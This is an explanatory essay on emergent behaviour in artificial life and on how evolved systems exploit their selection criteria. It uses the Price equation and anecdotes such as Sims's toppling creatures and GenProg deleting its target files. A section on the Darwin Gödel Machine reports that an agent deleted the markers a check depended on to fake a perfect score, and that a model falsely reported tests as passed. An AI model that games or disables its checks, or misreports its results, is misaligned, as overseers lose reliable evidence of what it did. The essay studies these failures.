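# Emergent and designed behaviour in artificial life: can evolved skills be trusted to serve their intended purpose?

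## Artificial life, and what makes a behaviour designed or emergent

Artificial life is the study of life-like processes in systems that people build and run under rules loosely borrowed from biology. The philosopher Mark Bedau, in *Artificial life* (2003), divides the field by material into "soft" (software), "hard" (robots and other hardware) and "wet" (biochemical) branches. Christopher Langton, who coined the field's name, wanted it to study life as it could be in any setting, with life on Earth as one case among others. Researchers usually work from the bottom up. They write rules for many simple parts, each of which responds only to what is near it, and observe how the whole behaves without specifying that behaviour themselves.

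Engineers have since adopted some of these techniques, especially simulated evolution, and so have had to ask whether anyone should rely on the results. *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life* (Ronald and Sipper, 2000) raises this question with a picture of a structurally stable bridge that Pablo Funes and Jordan Pollack had obtained by simulated evolution. Ronald and Sipper think the reader would not walk across it. It has no recognisable pillars, arches, frames, stays or cables, so it fails the familiarity check that people apply to food and aeroplanes. Ronald and Sipper grant that this reaction is partly emotional, but they also see some sense in it, because wide understanding of the theory behind a method is a real reason to trust its products.

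A bridge is much easier to check than a behaviour that came about in the same way, such as how a robot moves through a building. The bridge stands still, and an engineer can calculate the loads on it however odd it looks.

### Copying, variation and selection

Evolution needs something that makes copies, copies that sometimes differ from the original, and differences that affect which variants get copied next. None of this requires DNA. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that a computer can meet all three conditions by duplicating a data structure in memory, randomly changing parts of it, and favouring some of the results.

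Bedau gives the simple example of a program that searches for a short route between two cities. The program starts with a population of random itineraries, each written as a string that serves as its artificial chromosome. It scores each itinerary by the reciprocal of its total distance, so shorter routes score higher. It then replaces low scorers with altered copies of high scorers, made by changing an element at random (mutation) or joining pieces of two strings (crossover). After many rounds the population holds better routes, and nobody has had to understand why one itinerary beats another.

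In biological terms, the string is the genotype, and what it produces when it runs, such as a route, a gait or a calculation, is the phenotype. In the systems discussed here, the phenotype is mostly behaviour. Mutation changes the genotype, but selection acts only on the phenotype.

The selection criterion is whatever actually decides which variants get copied, and it takes two forms. In the first, which works like horse breeding, the researcher writes a formula, called the fitness function, that scores every variant. Lehman and colleagues suggest that the obvious formula for a legged robot is the distance it walks before it falls. The second form, implicit selection, has no score. Programs compete for memory or processor time, and those that copy themselves more become more common. Channon and Damper, in *Perpetuating evolutionary emergence*, trace the distinction to Norman Packard, who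 called the two forms "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" adaptation.

Some researchers give up the fitness function partly because good ones are hard to write. Channon and Damper cite an attempt by Zaera, Cliff and Bruten to evolve schooling in artificial fish, which failed because the team could not find a fitness function that captured what schooling is. The three concluded that writing an effective fitness function can be at least as difficult as writing the controller by hand. Channon and Damper also argue that a fitness function can select only for what it specifies, so anything else that appears must come from the system's own dynamics.

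A written score does not keep behaviour under its author's control. A score for distance walked, for example, leaves the gait open, because many gaits cover distance. Sipper (2013), in *Commentary on "Genetic Programming and Emergence"*, lists traits that he has repeatedly seen arise when he evolves computer programs, among them bloat (code that grows without working better), repetitive patterns and modularity. Nobody had explicitly selected for any of them.

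### Avida

Much of the best evidence on these questions comes from Avida, a software world that Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created at the California Institute of Technology in 1993. It contains short computer programs that copy themselves, instruction by instruction, into a new stretch of memory, sometimes with errors. Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues (2013) recount in *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* that in Avida's forerunner, Thomas Ray's Tierra, the only pressure was to copy fast, so programs grew shorter and shorter. Avida added a reward for computation. If a program takes in binary numbers and outputs a result that matches a logic task such as AND or OR, it receives extra processor time and copies itself sooner.

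The experimenter therefore chooses which behaviours the environment rewards, but does not score the programs. *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms* emphasises that replication rates result from how each genotype runs in its environment and are not set by the user. This places Avida somewhere between selective breeding and natural selection.

It also allows researchers to measure how loosely a program's code is linked to its behaviour. Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues (2017), in *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism*, studied programs of 100 instructions drawn from a set of 26, which makes 26<sup>100</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>141</sup>, possible genotypes. They tracked nine logic tasks, and a program may perform any subset of them, so there are 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 possible behaviours. The team had to draw about 1.5 billion random genotypes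 to find 1,000 that could copy themselves, and none of those performed a logic task. Populations that started from these 1,000 programs and evolved under selection for the tasks together found all 512 behaviours, though two of the behaviours appeared in only one population each.

The team then compared programs that behave alike and, for each of the 512 behaviours, found pairs that differ at all 100 positions. A search for shared sequences found only a small common fragment among the simplest behaviours, because what an instruction does depends on the instructions around it. So even though Avida programs have only 100 instructions and every rule of their world is public, someone who knows exactly what a program does still knows next to nothing about its code. Nor can they recognise a behaviour in a new program by looking for a familiar sequence.

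### The emergence test

A behaviour is designed when a designer specified it and can derive it from the specification. It is emergent when it arises from the interaction or adaptation of parts whose rules do not mention it. In the 1990s, artificial life researchers used the word "emergent" very freely. In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (1999), Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère complained of a double standard. When a bank's accounting program does something unexpected, the programmer starts debugging, but when a society of simulated agents does, the researcher may record it as "emergent behavior".

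They proposed a test, modelled on Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, with three conditions:

- **Design.** The designer has built the system by describing local interactions between its components, in a language L1.
- **Observation.** The observer knows the design fully, but describes what the running system does as a whole in another language, L2.
- **Surprise.** The causal link between what the designer wrote in L1 and what the observer sees in L2 is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

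They qualify the third condition. People are easily surprised, so a moment's astonishment counts for little. Surprise should instead be judged by how hard the observer has to work to get from L1 to L2, and whether the observer is still surprised afterwards.

Langton's ant passes the test. It moves on a grid of black and white cells, and its L1 consists of two rules: on a white cell it paints the cell black and turns right, and on a black cell it paints the cell white and turns left. Over tens of thousands of moves the ant builds a "highway", a repeating strip of fixed width that extends indefinitely, which is almost as strange to someone who knows the rules. A wall-following robot fails the test. Its controller has one routine for avoiding obstacles and another for seeking walls. The roboticist Luc Steels had called its wall-following emergent because nothing in the robot senses or uses "equal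 distance from the wall". Ronald and colleagues reply that anyone who knows the two routines can work out what they will do together. Steels is right by the plain definition above, but the test covers only emergent behaviours that their own designers cannot readily derive.

Ronald and Sipper later applied the test to engineering, using invented scenarios. In one, a motel chain orders a building and describes it in L2, giving the number of rooms, the plot of land and the budget. The engineer translates this into L1, as a layout of prefabricated units with corridors and ducts, then translates back to find the cost. If the client wants more rooms, the engineer lengthens a wing and checks again. Theory covers the translation in both directions, so nothing should surprise anyone.

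Then the mayor of a town orders a scanner for the entrance to city hall, to recognise known troublemakers by their faces. The engineer trains a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical connection weights learned from examples. It recognises 98.5% of faces in the laboratory but only 2.3% on its first day at the door. The engineer eventually finds that the lighting is different, but this explanation is in L2. The engineer cannot explain the failure in terms of neurons and weights, and can only retrain the network on site. The percentages are invented and are not evidence about real scanners. Ronald and Sipper also mention a real product, the Apple Newton, a hand-held computer whose handwriting recogniser was widely ridiculed.

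Evolving populations widen the gap further. In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) describe an evolved robot's L1 as sensor readings and motor commands, and its L2 as activities such as wandering, flocking or foraging. They note in passing that the fitness function is usually written in L2. I think this is where evolution differs most from the motel example. The motel's engineer translated between the two languages and could retrace every step, whereas the designer of an evolved robot specifies a goal in L2, copying and selection produce the L1, and no person ever translates between them. Ronald and Sipper's invented example is a robot that clears litter from offices at night. It picks up 72% of the items it finds and the client is delighted, but the designer can offer only partial descriptions and educated guesses about how it works. If the client moves to another building,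 the designer has to evolve the robot again.

Ronald and Sipper derive three grades of surprise from these cases. Classical engineering aims at "unsurprise", as with the motel. Engineers who use neural networks or evolution settle for "unsurprising surprise". They cannot fully explain why the device works, but they expected that, and the surprise stays within known bounds. "Surprising surprise" takes everyone aback. A researcher hoping to create a new form of life would welcome it, but in engineering it is nearly always bad news, as it was on the scanner's first morning at city hall.

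The middle grade is less reassuring than it sounds. The scanner's designer was as ignorant on the day of the demonstration as on the day of the failure, and only the lighting had changed. Someone who cannot get from L1 to L2 can find the limits of the surprise only by trying the device out. Ronald and Sipper therefore demand that any technology diagnosed as emergent undergo stringent testing before sale.

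### Whose surprise?

An obvious objection is that surprise depends on the observer. Ronald and colleagues themselves give the best example against their view. In 1987 Craig Reynolds published a simulation of birds that steer by three rules (avoid crowding, match your neighbours' heading, move towards their average position). The birds flock convincingly, parting around an obstacle and rejoining behind it, and this was a clear case of emergence at the time. Ronald and colleagues admit that by 1999, although the simulation's rules had not changed, the technique was so common in computer graphics that it might no longer count as emergent.

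*The Machine as Data (2015)* accordingly faults the test for relying on subjective judgement, and others have looked for a criterion that needs no observer. Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, proposes computational irreducibility, which means that there is no quicker way to find a process's outcome than to go through every step. Some philosophers define "weak" emergence in this way. *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean (2024)* asks whether the rule that translates small-scale states into large-scale ones can be stated briefly. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours, there is no brief rule for the travelling shapes called gliders, because defining a glider more or less requires listing its cells. Gershenson (2021), in *Emergence in artificial life*, defines emergence as information present at one scale and absent at another, but he also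 holds that information is relative to whoever perceives it, so his definition still depends on an observer. Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, think the search for an observer-free criterion is mistaken and that whether something counts as emergent depends more on the observer's perception and tacit knowledge than on the system. In their example, hundreds of lights form a bird in a drone show, and engineers tend to call the display a swarm while biologists do not.

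This dispute matters a good deal for the philosophy of emergence but less for trust, because the observer is then the particular person who has to vouch for the device. Whether that person can derive the device's behaviour from its design is a factual question, and the answer may properly change as people learn. If animators today can predict how a change to Reynolds's rules will affect the flock, then flocking has become more trustworthy in their hands, although the program is the same.

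However, surprise is a poor gauge of this. Lehman and colleagues warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was predictable once one knows it. Surprise can also fade with habit. In 2000, engineers were already using neural networks routinely, though they could explain them no better than before. The part of the test worth keeping is the gap between L1 and L2 and the question of who can cross it.

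### Purpose, criterion and goal

Even if someone can cross it, the behaviour may still serve the wrong purpose. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) distinguish three levels at which one can ask what an adapted system is for.

The intended purpose (their term is "ideal objective") is everything the designer wants, including what the designer never wrote down. Someone who wants a robot to solve a problem also wants it to do so without hurting people. The selection criterion ("explicit incentives") is the pressure that drives the search. The agent's own goal ("agent incentives") exists only where the search produces agents that themselves learn or plan. An evolved bridge has no goal of its own, and neither does an Avida program that runs through a fixed list of instructions.

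In their example of a robot vacuum cleaner, the criterion differs from the purpose. The owner wants a clean floor, but the designer rewards the robot for collecting dirt. A robot that punctures its own bag can collect the same dirt for ever, which meets the criterion and leaves the floor filthy. This mistake is easy to make because the criterion and the purpose are both written in L2 and sound almost the same.

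Ecoffet and colleagues use human beings to illustrate how goals can diverge from the criterion that selection applies. Natural selection favoured survival and reproduction, but people pursue food, sex and much else that used to go along with them. Hunger was a good stand-in when food was scarce. In rich countries, more people now die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation, and birth control separates sexual desire from its reproductive effect. A change in surroundings was enough to cause this, without any change in the criterion. They do not regard the gap as simply a defect, since they credit much of what is valuable in human life, including justice and creativity, to people's ability to pursue something other than reproduction.

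The gap between the first two levels depends on the kind of search. Someone who trains a classifier wants accuracy and rewards it. In open-ended search, which is meant to keep producing new kinds of results with no fixed final target, the researcher may hope for intelligence but reward only survival, betting that survival in a rich enough world will eventually require intelligence. Ecoffet and colleagues compare such a researcher to the regulator of an economy, who sets incentives but does not choose the products, and they expect this indirectness to make safety harder to ensure.

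### Four questions about trust

It helps to split the question of whether any of these systems can be trusted into four narrower ones. Can anyone *predict* which behaviour will evolve from a given start, and what it will do in a new situation? Can anyone *test* it under conditions close enough to those in which it will be used? Can anyone *inspect* it and explain in L1 terms what it does in L2? Can anyone *keep it within limits*, both while it evolves and once it is in use?

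A system can do well on one criterion and badly on another. Ronald and Sipper describe an evolutionary algorithm that packs products onto pallets. Its running time varies wildly from one run to the next, but that hardly matters to the customer, who can look at the finished packing and see that it fits. They contrast this with a program that distributes traffic among web servers. It may be correctly built and work well for months, then degrade abruptly when the servers reach saturation, and tests at ordinary loads would not reveal this. The face scanner was tested, but in the wrong light, and its designer could not make up for that by inspection.

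Limits on the search raise another difficulty, because the search may do harm before it produces anything to examine. A robot that learns to walk by trial and error can break itself on a bad trial. Ecoffet and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether a search could find good controllers without ever trying a catastrophic one, and what trade-offs such a guarantee would require. Tight limits may also keep a search from finding the unexpected solutions that evolution was chosen to find.

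## How a selection criterion parts from its purpose

The vacuum cleaner that punctures its own bag is an invented example, but the same problem can arise wherever selection acts on one quantity, because other quantities change along with it. Biologists can calculate these changes exactly with an equation that George Price published in 1970. It holds for any population of parents and offspring, so it applies to evolving programs as well as birds.

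### The Price equation

Pick any trait that one can express as a number. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) gives the equation in a form that, after division by mean fitness, reads:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

- z is the trait value of one individual and z̄ is the population's mean, so Δz̄ is the change in that mean over one generation.
- w is an individual's fitness, meaning the number of offspring it leaves, and w̄ is the mean fitness.
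- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait: the mean of their product minus the product of their means. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring, and negative if they tend to leave fewer.
- Δz, without the bar, is the difference in the trait between a parent and its offspring. E(w Δz) averages this difference over all parents, weighting each by its number of offspring.

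The first term is the effect of selection. The second is the effect of transmission, which includes mutation and anything else that makes offspring differ from their parents. *The ‘algebra of evolution’* explains that no third term is needed because a population's mean depends only on how common each class of individual is and on the trait value within each class. The second term is weighted by how many offspring each individual leaves. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) gives the example of very sick individuals whose offspring would differ greatly from them. If the sick leave no offspring, that difference adds nothing to the change in the population.

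Suppose a designer wants creatures that walk, and scores them for speed. Let z be the share of a creature's motion that comes from stepping rather than sliding or toppling. Four creatures score 1, 2, 3 and 6 for speed, and their z values are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0, because the fastest one just falls over. Each leaves offspring in proportion to its score, and the offspring are exact copies, so the transmission term is zero.

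The mean score is 3 and the mean share of stepping is 0.575. The products of score and share are 0.9, 1.6, 1.8 and 0, with a mean of 1.075. The covariance is therefore 1.075 − 3 × 0.575 = −0.65, and dividing by the mean score gives −0.217. The mean share of stepping falls from 0.575 to about 0.358 in one generation.

The equation describes a single step. As *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) points out, nobody can repeat the calculation for later generations from the means alone, because it requires the full distribution of the trait. With only four types of creature, the full distribution is easy to follow:

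| Generation | Share of creatures that fall | Mean speed | Mean share of stepping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 3.0 | 0.575 |
| 1 | 50% | 4.2 | 0.358 |
| 2 | 72% | 5.0 | 0.190 |
| 3 | 86% | 5.5 | 0.093 |

Selection advances a purpose only to the extent that the purpose covaries with the score. Here the covariance is negative from the start, but a designer who looked only at the speed column would think the experiment was going well.

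Even a positive covariance between walking skill and fitness would not show a designer that walking causes the high scores. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) lists three possible explanations for such a covariance: the trait may cause high fitness, high fitness may cause the trait, or a third factor may cause both. Stronger joints, for instance, might make a creature both faster and better at stepping.

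### Goodhart's law

Speed is still a reasonable thing to reward. In a hypothetical earlier population, three creatures score 1, 2 and 3 for speed, with shares of stepping of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The better walkers are faster, so the covariance between speed and stepping is positive, and one generation of selection would raise mean stepping from 0.5 to 0.567. If a mutation adds a fourth creature before selection acts, and it scores 6 by toppling over without stepping, mean stepping starts at 0.375 and one generation of selection lowers it to 0.283. The relation between speed and stepping among the first three creatures is unchanged, but the fourth makes the covariance negative for the whole population.

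This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure that tracks something well tends to stop doing so once people optimize for it. The trouble comes at the extremes because covariance weights each individual by its distance from the mean score. One very high scorer can therefore outweigh many ordinary ones, and selection then multiplies that individual. The designer had judged the score by the creatures that came to mind, such as animals and earlier robots, which all got their speed by walking.

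Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole in a measure is often simpler than achieving what the measure stands for. Toppling requires a tall, stiff body, while walking requires several limbs that move in the right order, so a search that tries small random changes will usually find the tall body first.

### Falling, jumping and program repair

The toppling creature is based on a 1994 experiment by Karl Sims, who evolved creatures made of connected blocks in a simulated world with gravity and friction. Small neural networks drove their joints. Sims scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during a life of ten simulated seconds, and hoped for limbs or snakelike motion. According to Lehman and colleagues, the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some added a somersault to travel further. In a test that short, a single fall can account for much of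 a creature's average speed.

Sims's repair did not touch the speed formula. He gave each creature time to settle before any motion counted, so that it had already spent the energy stored in its initial height. That put a stop to the falling. (His creatures also exploited errors in the simulated physics, which is a fault in the world and not in the score.)

Peter Krcah later bred similar creatures to jump, but his fix to the scoring rule was less successful. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres. Occasionally it produced a tall tower that stood still, because a tower's centre of gravity is high even without jumping. Krcah therefore changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. A motionless tower gains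 nothing under this rule, because its base does not move.

Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times better. They were extremely tall, with a few large blocks like a head on top of a long thin pole. At the start, such a creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot, the block that counted towards the score, up into the air. The scores alone looked like a great success, but Krcah discovered the fall by looking at the creatures. The second score had closed the first loophole and opened another that produced higher scores.

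GenProg repairs faulty computer programs by evolving changes to their code. The user writes a set of tests, and programs that pass more of them leave more offspring. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers to be out of order. Nobody had written a test to check that the output contained the numbers from the input, because any human programmer would have taken that for granted.

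In another experiment, programs scored higher the closer their output was to a target output stored in text files. After several generations, the whole population suddenly had perfect scores, although the programs were plainly still broken. One program had deleted the target files, and without them the comparison gave every program a perfect score. In terms of the Price equation, this is worse than a negative covariance, because when all programs have the same fitness, fitness covaries with nothing and selection stops.

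When a third project limited how much processor time a program could use, GenProg evolved programs that slept for ever. Lehman and colleagues report that in all these cases the researchers eventually obtained properly repaired programs by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour. Each of these changes addressed a loophole that someone had already noticed.

Sometimes a selection criterion omits a requirement so obvious to experts that no one thinks to write it down. Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that beat earlier computer-optimised designs by a factor of two and met every formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick, because no specification required the system to fit in a telescope. Marc Schoenauer and his collaborators inferred underground rock layers from the echoes of explosions, using a standard criterion from geology. The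 criterion did not require that the rocks could exist, and it gave very high scores to piles of jumbled polyhedral rocks that a specialist dismissed at sight.

### What 32 anecdotes can show

Almost all of these cases come from one collection, whose method limits what we can infer from it. Lehman and his co-organisers asked for stories on mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution, received 90 submissions, and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. The fraction chosen reflects the organisers' preferences and can't be used to estimate how often a fitness function fails, because nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd happened. Researchers with a surprising story also had more reason to respond than those whose experiments had gone as expected.

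Other biases work in the opposite direction and make the collection undercount exploits. Scientific articles usually report the final, successful experiment as though it were the only one, so failed fitness functions rarely reach print. The collection also includes only exploits that somebody noticed. Krcah's pole-vaulters looked absurd, but a creature that got a tenth of its score from an exploit might have passed for a good jumper.

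Lehman and colleagues think digital evolution probably surprises researchers most often by selecting for something other than what they intended. They suggest that future work could survey researchers to find out how often they are surprised. Until then, the claim about frequency is an informed opinion from people with long experience. The collection is much better evidence for the narrower claim that competent researchers chose simple, sensible scores and selection raised those scores in ways that defeated their purpose, in fields as different as optics, robotics and software repair.

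Chemists who evolve proteins in the laboratory independently learned the same lesson, which they call the first rule of directed evolution: "you get what you select for". Measuring the exact property they want is often slow, so they select for one that is quicker to measure and should accompany it. They frequently get proteins with the measured property but not the one they wanted.

### Pressures that nobody wrote

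In the cases so far, the score has been wrong or incomplete. Even a correct score is not enough, because a program's descendants also depend on how well its offspring survive the copying.

Bloat, the growth of useless code in evolved programs, is one of the traits Sipper listed that nobody had selected for. In early experiments, programs grew so large that running them greatly slowed the search, yet much of their code could be removed without changing what they did. Researchers eventually worked out that the junk gave programs an advantage. Most random changes to working code damage it, and junk makes a change less likely to hit working code. Suppose that copying a program changes exactly one instruction at random. If the program has ten working instructions and no junk, the change always alters a working instruction. If it also has ninety junk instructions, nine out of ten offspring will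 work exactly as their parent did. Both programs have the same score, but the one with junk will have more grandchildren because more of its offspring still work.

In the Price equation, this advantage arises in the transmission term. Let z be the score. Mutation usually lowers it, so Δz is negative on average, and anything that shields offspring from mutation makes the loss smaller. Selection then makes the shielded lineages more common, whatever the fitness function contains.

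Lehman and colleagues report that bloated programs conflict with the programmer's aims in two ways. They use more and more memory and computing time and, more seriously, they slow further improvement, because improvement depends on changes that affect behaviour, and such changes are rare in a program that is mostly junk. Evolution hindered further improvement more directly when researchers let digital organisms evolve their own mutation rates. The organisms evolved to switch mutation off altogether, contrary to the conventional view that evolving the rates would improve results. This protected their offspring in the short run but ended adaptation in the long run. Researchers can prevent the effect by using searches that do not force evolution to concentrate on short-term gains in fitness. A score that described the desired behaviour more accurately would not have helped, because the score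 was not the source of the pressure.

### Selection that starts by itself

*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) presents as its main system BFF, which has no score, no task and, at the start, nothing that copies itself. Tierra and Avida, described earlier, both begin with a self-copying program that a person wrote. BFF begins with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. Each string is a program in a language with ten instructions, and every other byte value does nothing or serves as data. In each round, or epoch, the system joins the strings in random pairs, runs each pair as a single program, and separates the halves. A program reads and writes on the same tape that holds its code, so running a pair usually alters both strings. One type of instruction copies a single byte from one place to another, but no rule provides for copying a whole program.

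In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the population within 16,000 epochs. The copier the team analysed is a short loop that writes itself, byte by byte, over whatever program it meets. Once such a program exists, the population has a selection criterion that nobody had to write, and everything afterwards is selected for success in copying.

How the first copier arises is less certain than it seemed in 2024. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had good reasons to attribute it mainly to programs modifying themselves and each other. Takeovers happened about as often when they turned random mutation off, and only 3 of 1,000 runs had a takeover within the first 128 epochs, so the initial random strings usually did not contain copiers. However, they detected a copier only once it had spread. When they planted one hand-written copier in a random population, it took over in only 22% of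 runs, so many copiers may have arisen and died out undetected.

In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), a group that includes two members of the original team, built a detector that tests individual programs. It pairs each candidate with random strings, runs it for five rounds of copying and checks whether enough of its bytes are preserved. The interacting population produced its first copier after about 5 million tested programs on average, compared with 29 million for strings of uniformly random bytes and only 450,000 for random strings in which about half the bytes were instructions. Interaction therefore needed fewer tests than uniform sampling but more than sampling with a simple adjustment, which hardly makes it a special creative force. When the researchers stopped programs from combining copied pieces beyond a set limit, copiers still arose but no longer took over.

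The revised account distinguishes more clearly between the origin of the first copier, which needs only chance, and its spread, which requires programs to interact. The main 2024 result, that selection can begin in a system whose designers specified no goal, still holds under this account.

Copiers do not arise in every programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, in which the shortest copier they could write is 60 bytes long. They also tried a variant that allows a 25-byte copier. Neither produced a copier, even after billions of executions, although planted copiers spread quickly and often. In contrast, a version of Forth allows a one-byte copier, and copiers took over in almost every run within 1,000 epochs. The length of the shortest copier probably matters a great deal, though the team does not think it is the only factor. They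 have no general theory that predicts which languages give rise to copiers.

Padding that resembles bloat appears in these systems as well. In one Forth world, where nobody had written a score, the programs lie along a single long tape and execution starts at random points. The copiers that evolve there tend to have a long stretch of useless code followed by a short working part. Starting in the middle of the working part usually causes an error. The useless stretch makes that less likely, but it also results in fewer copies.

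### A coding agent that removed the check

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the random mutation in these examples with changes proposed by a language model. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin version tests each change instead. It starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a fixed language model to read, write and run code. The agent studies its performance logs, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to an archive if it can still edit code. Agents with higher scores or fewer offspring so far are more likely to become parents.

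On the whole, these agents' scores evidently rose with their general coding ability. Over 80 rounds, performance on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, rose from 20% to 50%. Zhang and colleagues then tested the best agent on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages that had not been used to select it. The agent solved 28.9% of them, against 14.2% for the original agent. An agent evolved on Polyglot also improved on SWE-bench, though by less, from 20.0% to 24.5%.

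The exception came when the team used the system to try to correct a fault in the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released in 2024). Given very long inputs, the model sometimes wrote out a call to a software tool, and the tool's reply, without calling the tool. In one log, it wrote that six tests had passed when it had run none. To detect this, the team's code added markers to the record whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could earn up to 2 points, one for not imitating tool calls and one for using tools in every call to the model.

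In a run of 150 rounds, one agent legitimately scored 1.67. Its lineage had first improved the record of tool use and then removed invented tool calls from the output. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after two modifications by deleting the code that added the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. With no markers in the record for the model to imitate, the check detected no invented tool calls, although the model still made them.

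This happened even though the team had hidden the checking functions from the agents during self-modification. Such cheating was more frequent when the functions were visible, but hiding them did not prevent it, because the markers had to be in the agent's code and removing them was enough to cheat. Zhang and colleagues cite Goodhart's law in Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

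This closely resembles GenProg's deleted files, and using a language model as a better source of variation did not prevent it. A language model can propose changes that make sense, and deleting the markers was, in a way, a sensible means of scoring 2.0. Researchers have since changed how such systems choose parents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides the search by a measure of whole clades (an ancestor and all its descendants). This may well find better agents, but the new measure also needs to covary with what people want.

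### Faster search and a wrong target

More capable agents can try more variants, which raises the question of whether a better search would eventually correct a bad score. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, answer it with a mathematical model. In each generation the environment is in one of two states, and a different action succeeds in each. An individual's behaviour is its probability f of choosing the first action. If the first state occurs with probability p, a lineage grows fastest when f equals p, because it then spreads its risk in the right proportion. The growth it loses by behaving otherwise is

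R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

In Lo and Zhao's numerical example, p has just changed from 0.40 to 0.60, and most of the population still behaves according to the old value. A small lineage, one individual in 10,000, happens to have the right behaviour already. With natural selection alone, the population needs 145 generations on average to remove 99% of its loss. Lo and Zhao then let the majority search. In each generation, the majority creates variants that move part of the way towards a target, an evaluator keeps the closest one, and learning closes a further fraction of the gap. The same reduction in loss then takes 6.2 generations with one variant per generation and 3.9 with ten.

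They then make the evaluator wrong, so that search and learning lead to a value other than the correct one. They prove that progress, as the evaluator measures it, is in the long run exactly as fast as with a correct target, and that more variants make it faster still. But the true loss settles at its value at the wrong target instead of falling to zero, and extra search only gets the agents there sooner.

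The harm depends on the size of the error. If the evaluator's target is 0.55 instead of 0.60, the formula gives a loss that falls from 0.081 to 0.005, so the agents still gain most of the available benefit. If the target is 0.90, the loss rises from 0.081 to 0.311. Both cases count as successes by the evaluator's measure, although in the second the agents would have done better not to adapt.

The population can still recover, because in this model actual success determines who reproduces, whatever the evaluator reports. The small lineage with the right behaviour outgrows the others at a rate that depends on its advantage. It makes up half the population after roughly 30 generations when the target is at 0.90, but takes about 1,800 when the target is at 0.55. Selection on real outcomes therefore removes gross errors quickly but slight ones very slowly, and an overseer is least likely to notice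 the slight ones.

In this simple model, the evaluator's error is constant and every variant moves towards the target, so nothing corresponds to a creature that discovers falling. Recovery in the model also requires two things that an engineered system may lack: a lineage that already behaves correctly, and reproduction that depends on real outcomes. Lo and Zhao compare their result with the agent that deleted its markers. That experiment did have an honest agent, which scored 1.67 points, but the score also determined which agents were likely to become parents. The cheat scored higher, so the researchers had to notice the difference themselves.

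## How evolved behaviour exploits its environment

A fitness function can describe the intended purpose accurately and still reward the wrong behaviour, because the score also depends on the world in which the behaviour runs. If any feature of that world raises a variant's score, the variant leaves more copies, even if the designer does not know the feature exists. The feature can be an error in a simulator's arithmetic or a radio wave passing through the laboratory.

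*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a sequel to Lehman and colleagues' collection and covers machine learning more broadly. It traces many such surprises to constraints that human players respect without being told but that nobody implemented. Its 26 anecdotes, like the 32 in the earlier collection, are a selection, so they cannot show how often exploits occur.

### Errors in the simulator

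Researchers often evolve behaviour in simulation because a simulator can run much faster than the physical world, allowing many more generations. Simulators gain this speed by approximating physics. When Karl Sims tried to evolve swimming creatures, his simulator used Euler's method, which advances time in small steps and treats the forces calculated at the start of each step as constant until its end.

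The error is tiny for slow movements and can be huge for fast ones. A textbook case is a weight on a frictionless spring, which should keep the same energy for ever. Euler's method instead multiplies its energy at every step by

1 + ω²Δt²,

where Δt is the length of the step in seconds and ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a weight that swings once in about six seconds (ω = 1) gains about 1% in energy over one simulated second. A weight that swings about three times a second (ω = 20) gains 4% at every step, and after one second it has about fifty times the energy it started with.

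Sims's creatures were more complicated than springs, but they benefited from the same kind of error. Lehman and colleagues report that some of them twitched small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. A separate fault in the handling of collisions threw creatures into the air if they knocked two of their own corners together in a certain way. Sims's score for swimming was sound, and once he repaired the simulator, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed its physics.

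Nick Cheney and his collaborators had a similar experience with soft robots made of many small cells. To save computing time, their simulator estimated how long each time step could be and used longer steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. During a long step, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the collision and applied a force to push them out. This force gave the robots free energy, which made them vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. The team had to increase the damping on contact with the ground, raise the minimum body size and change how the simulator calculated its time steps.

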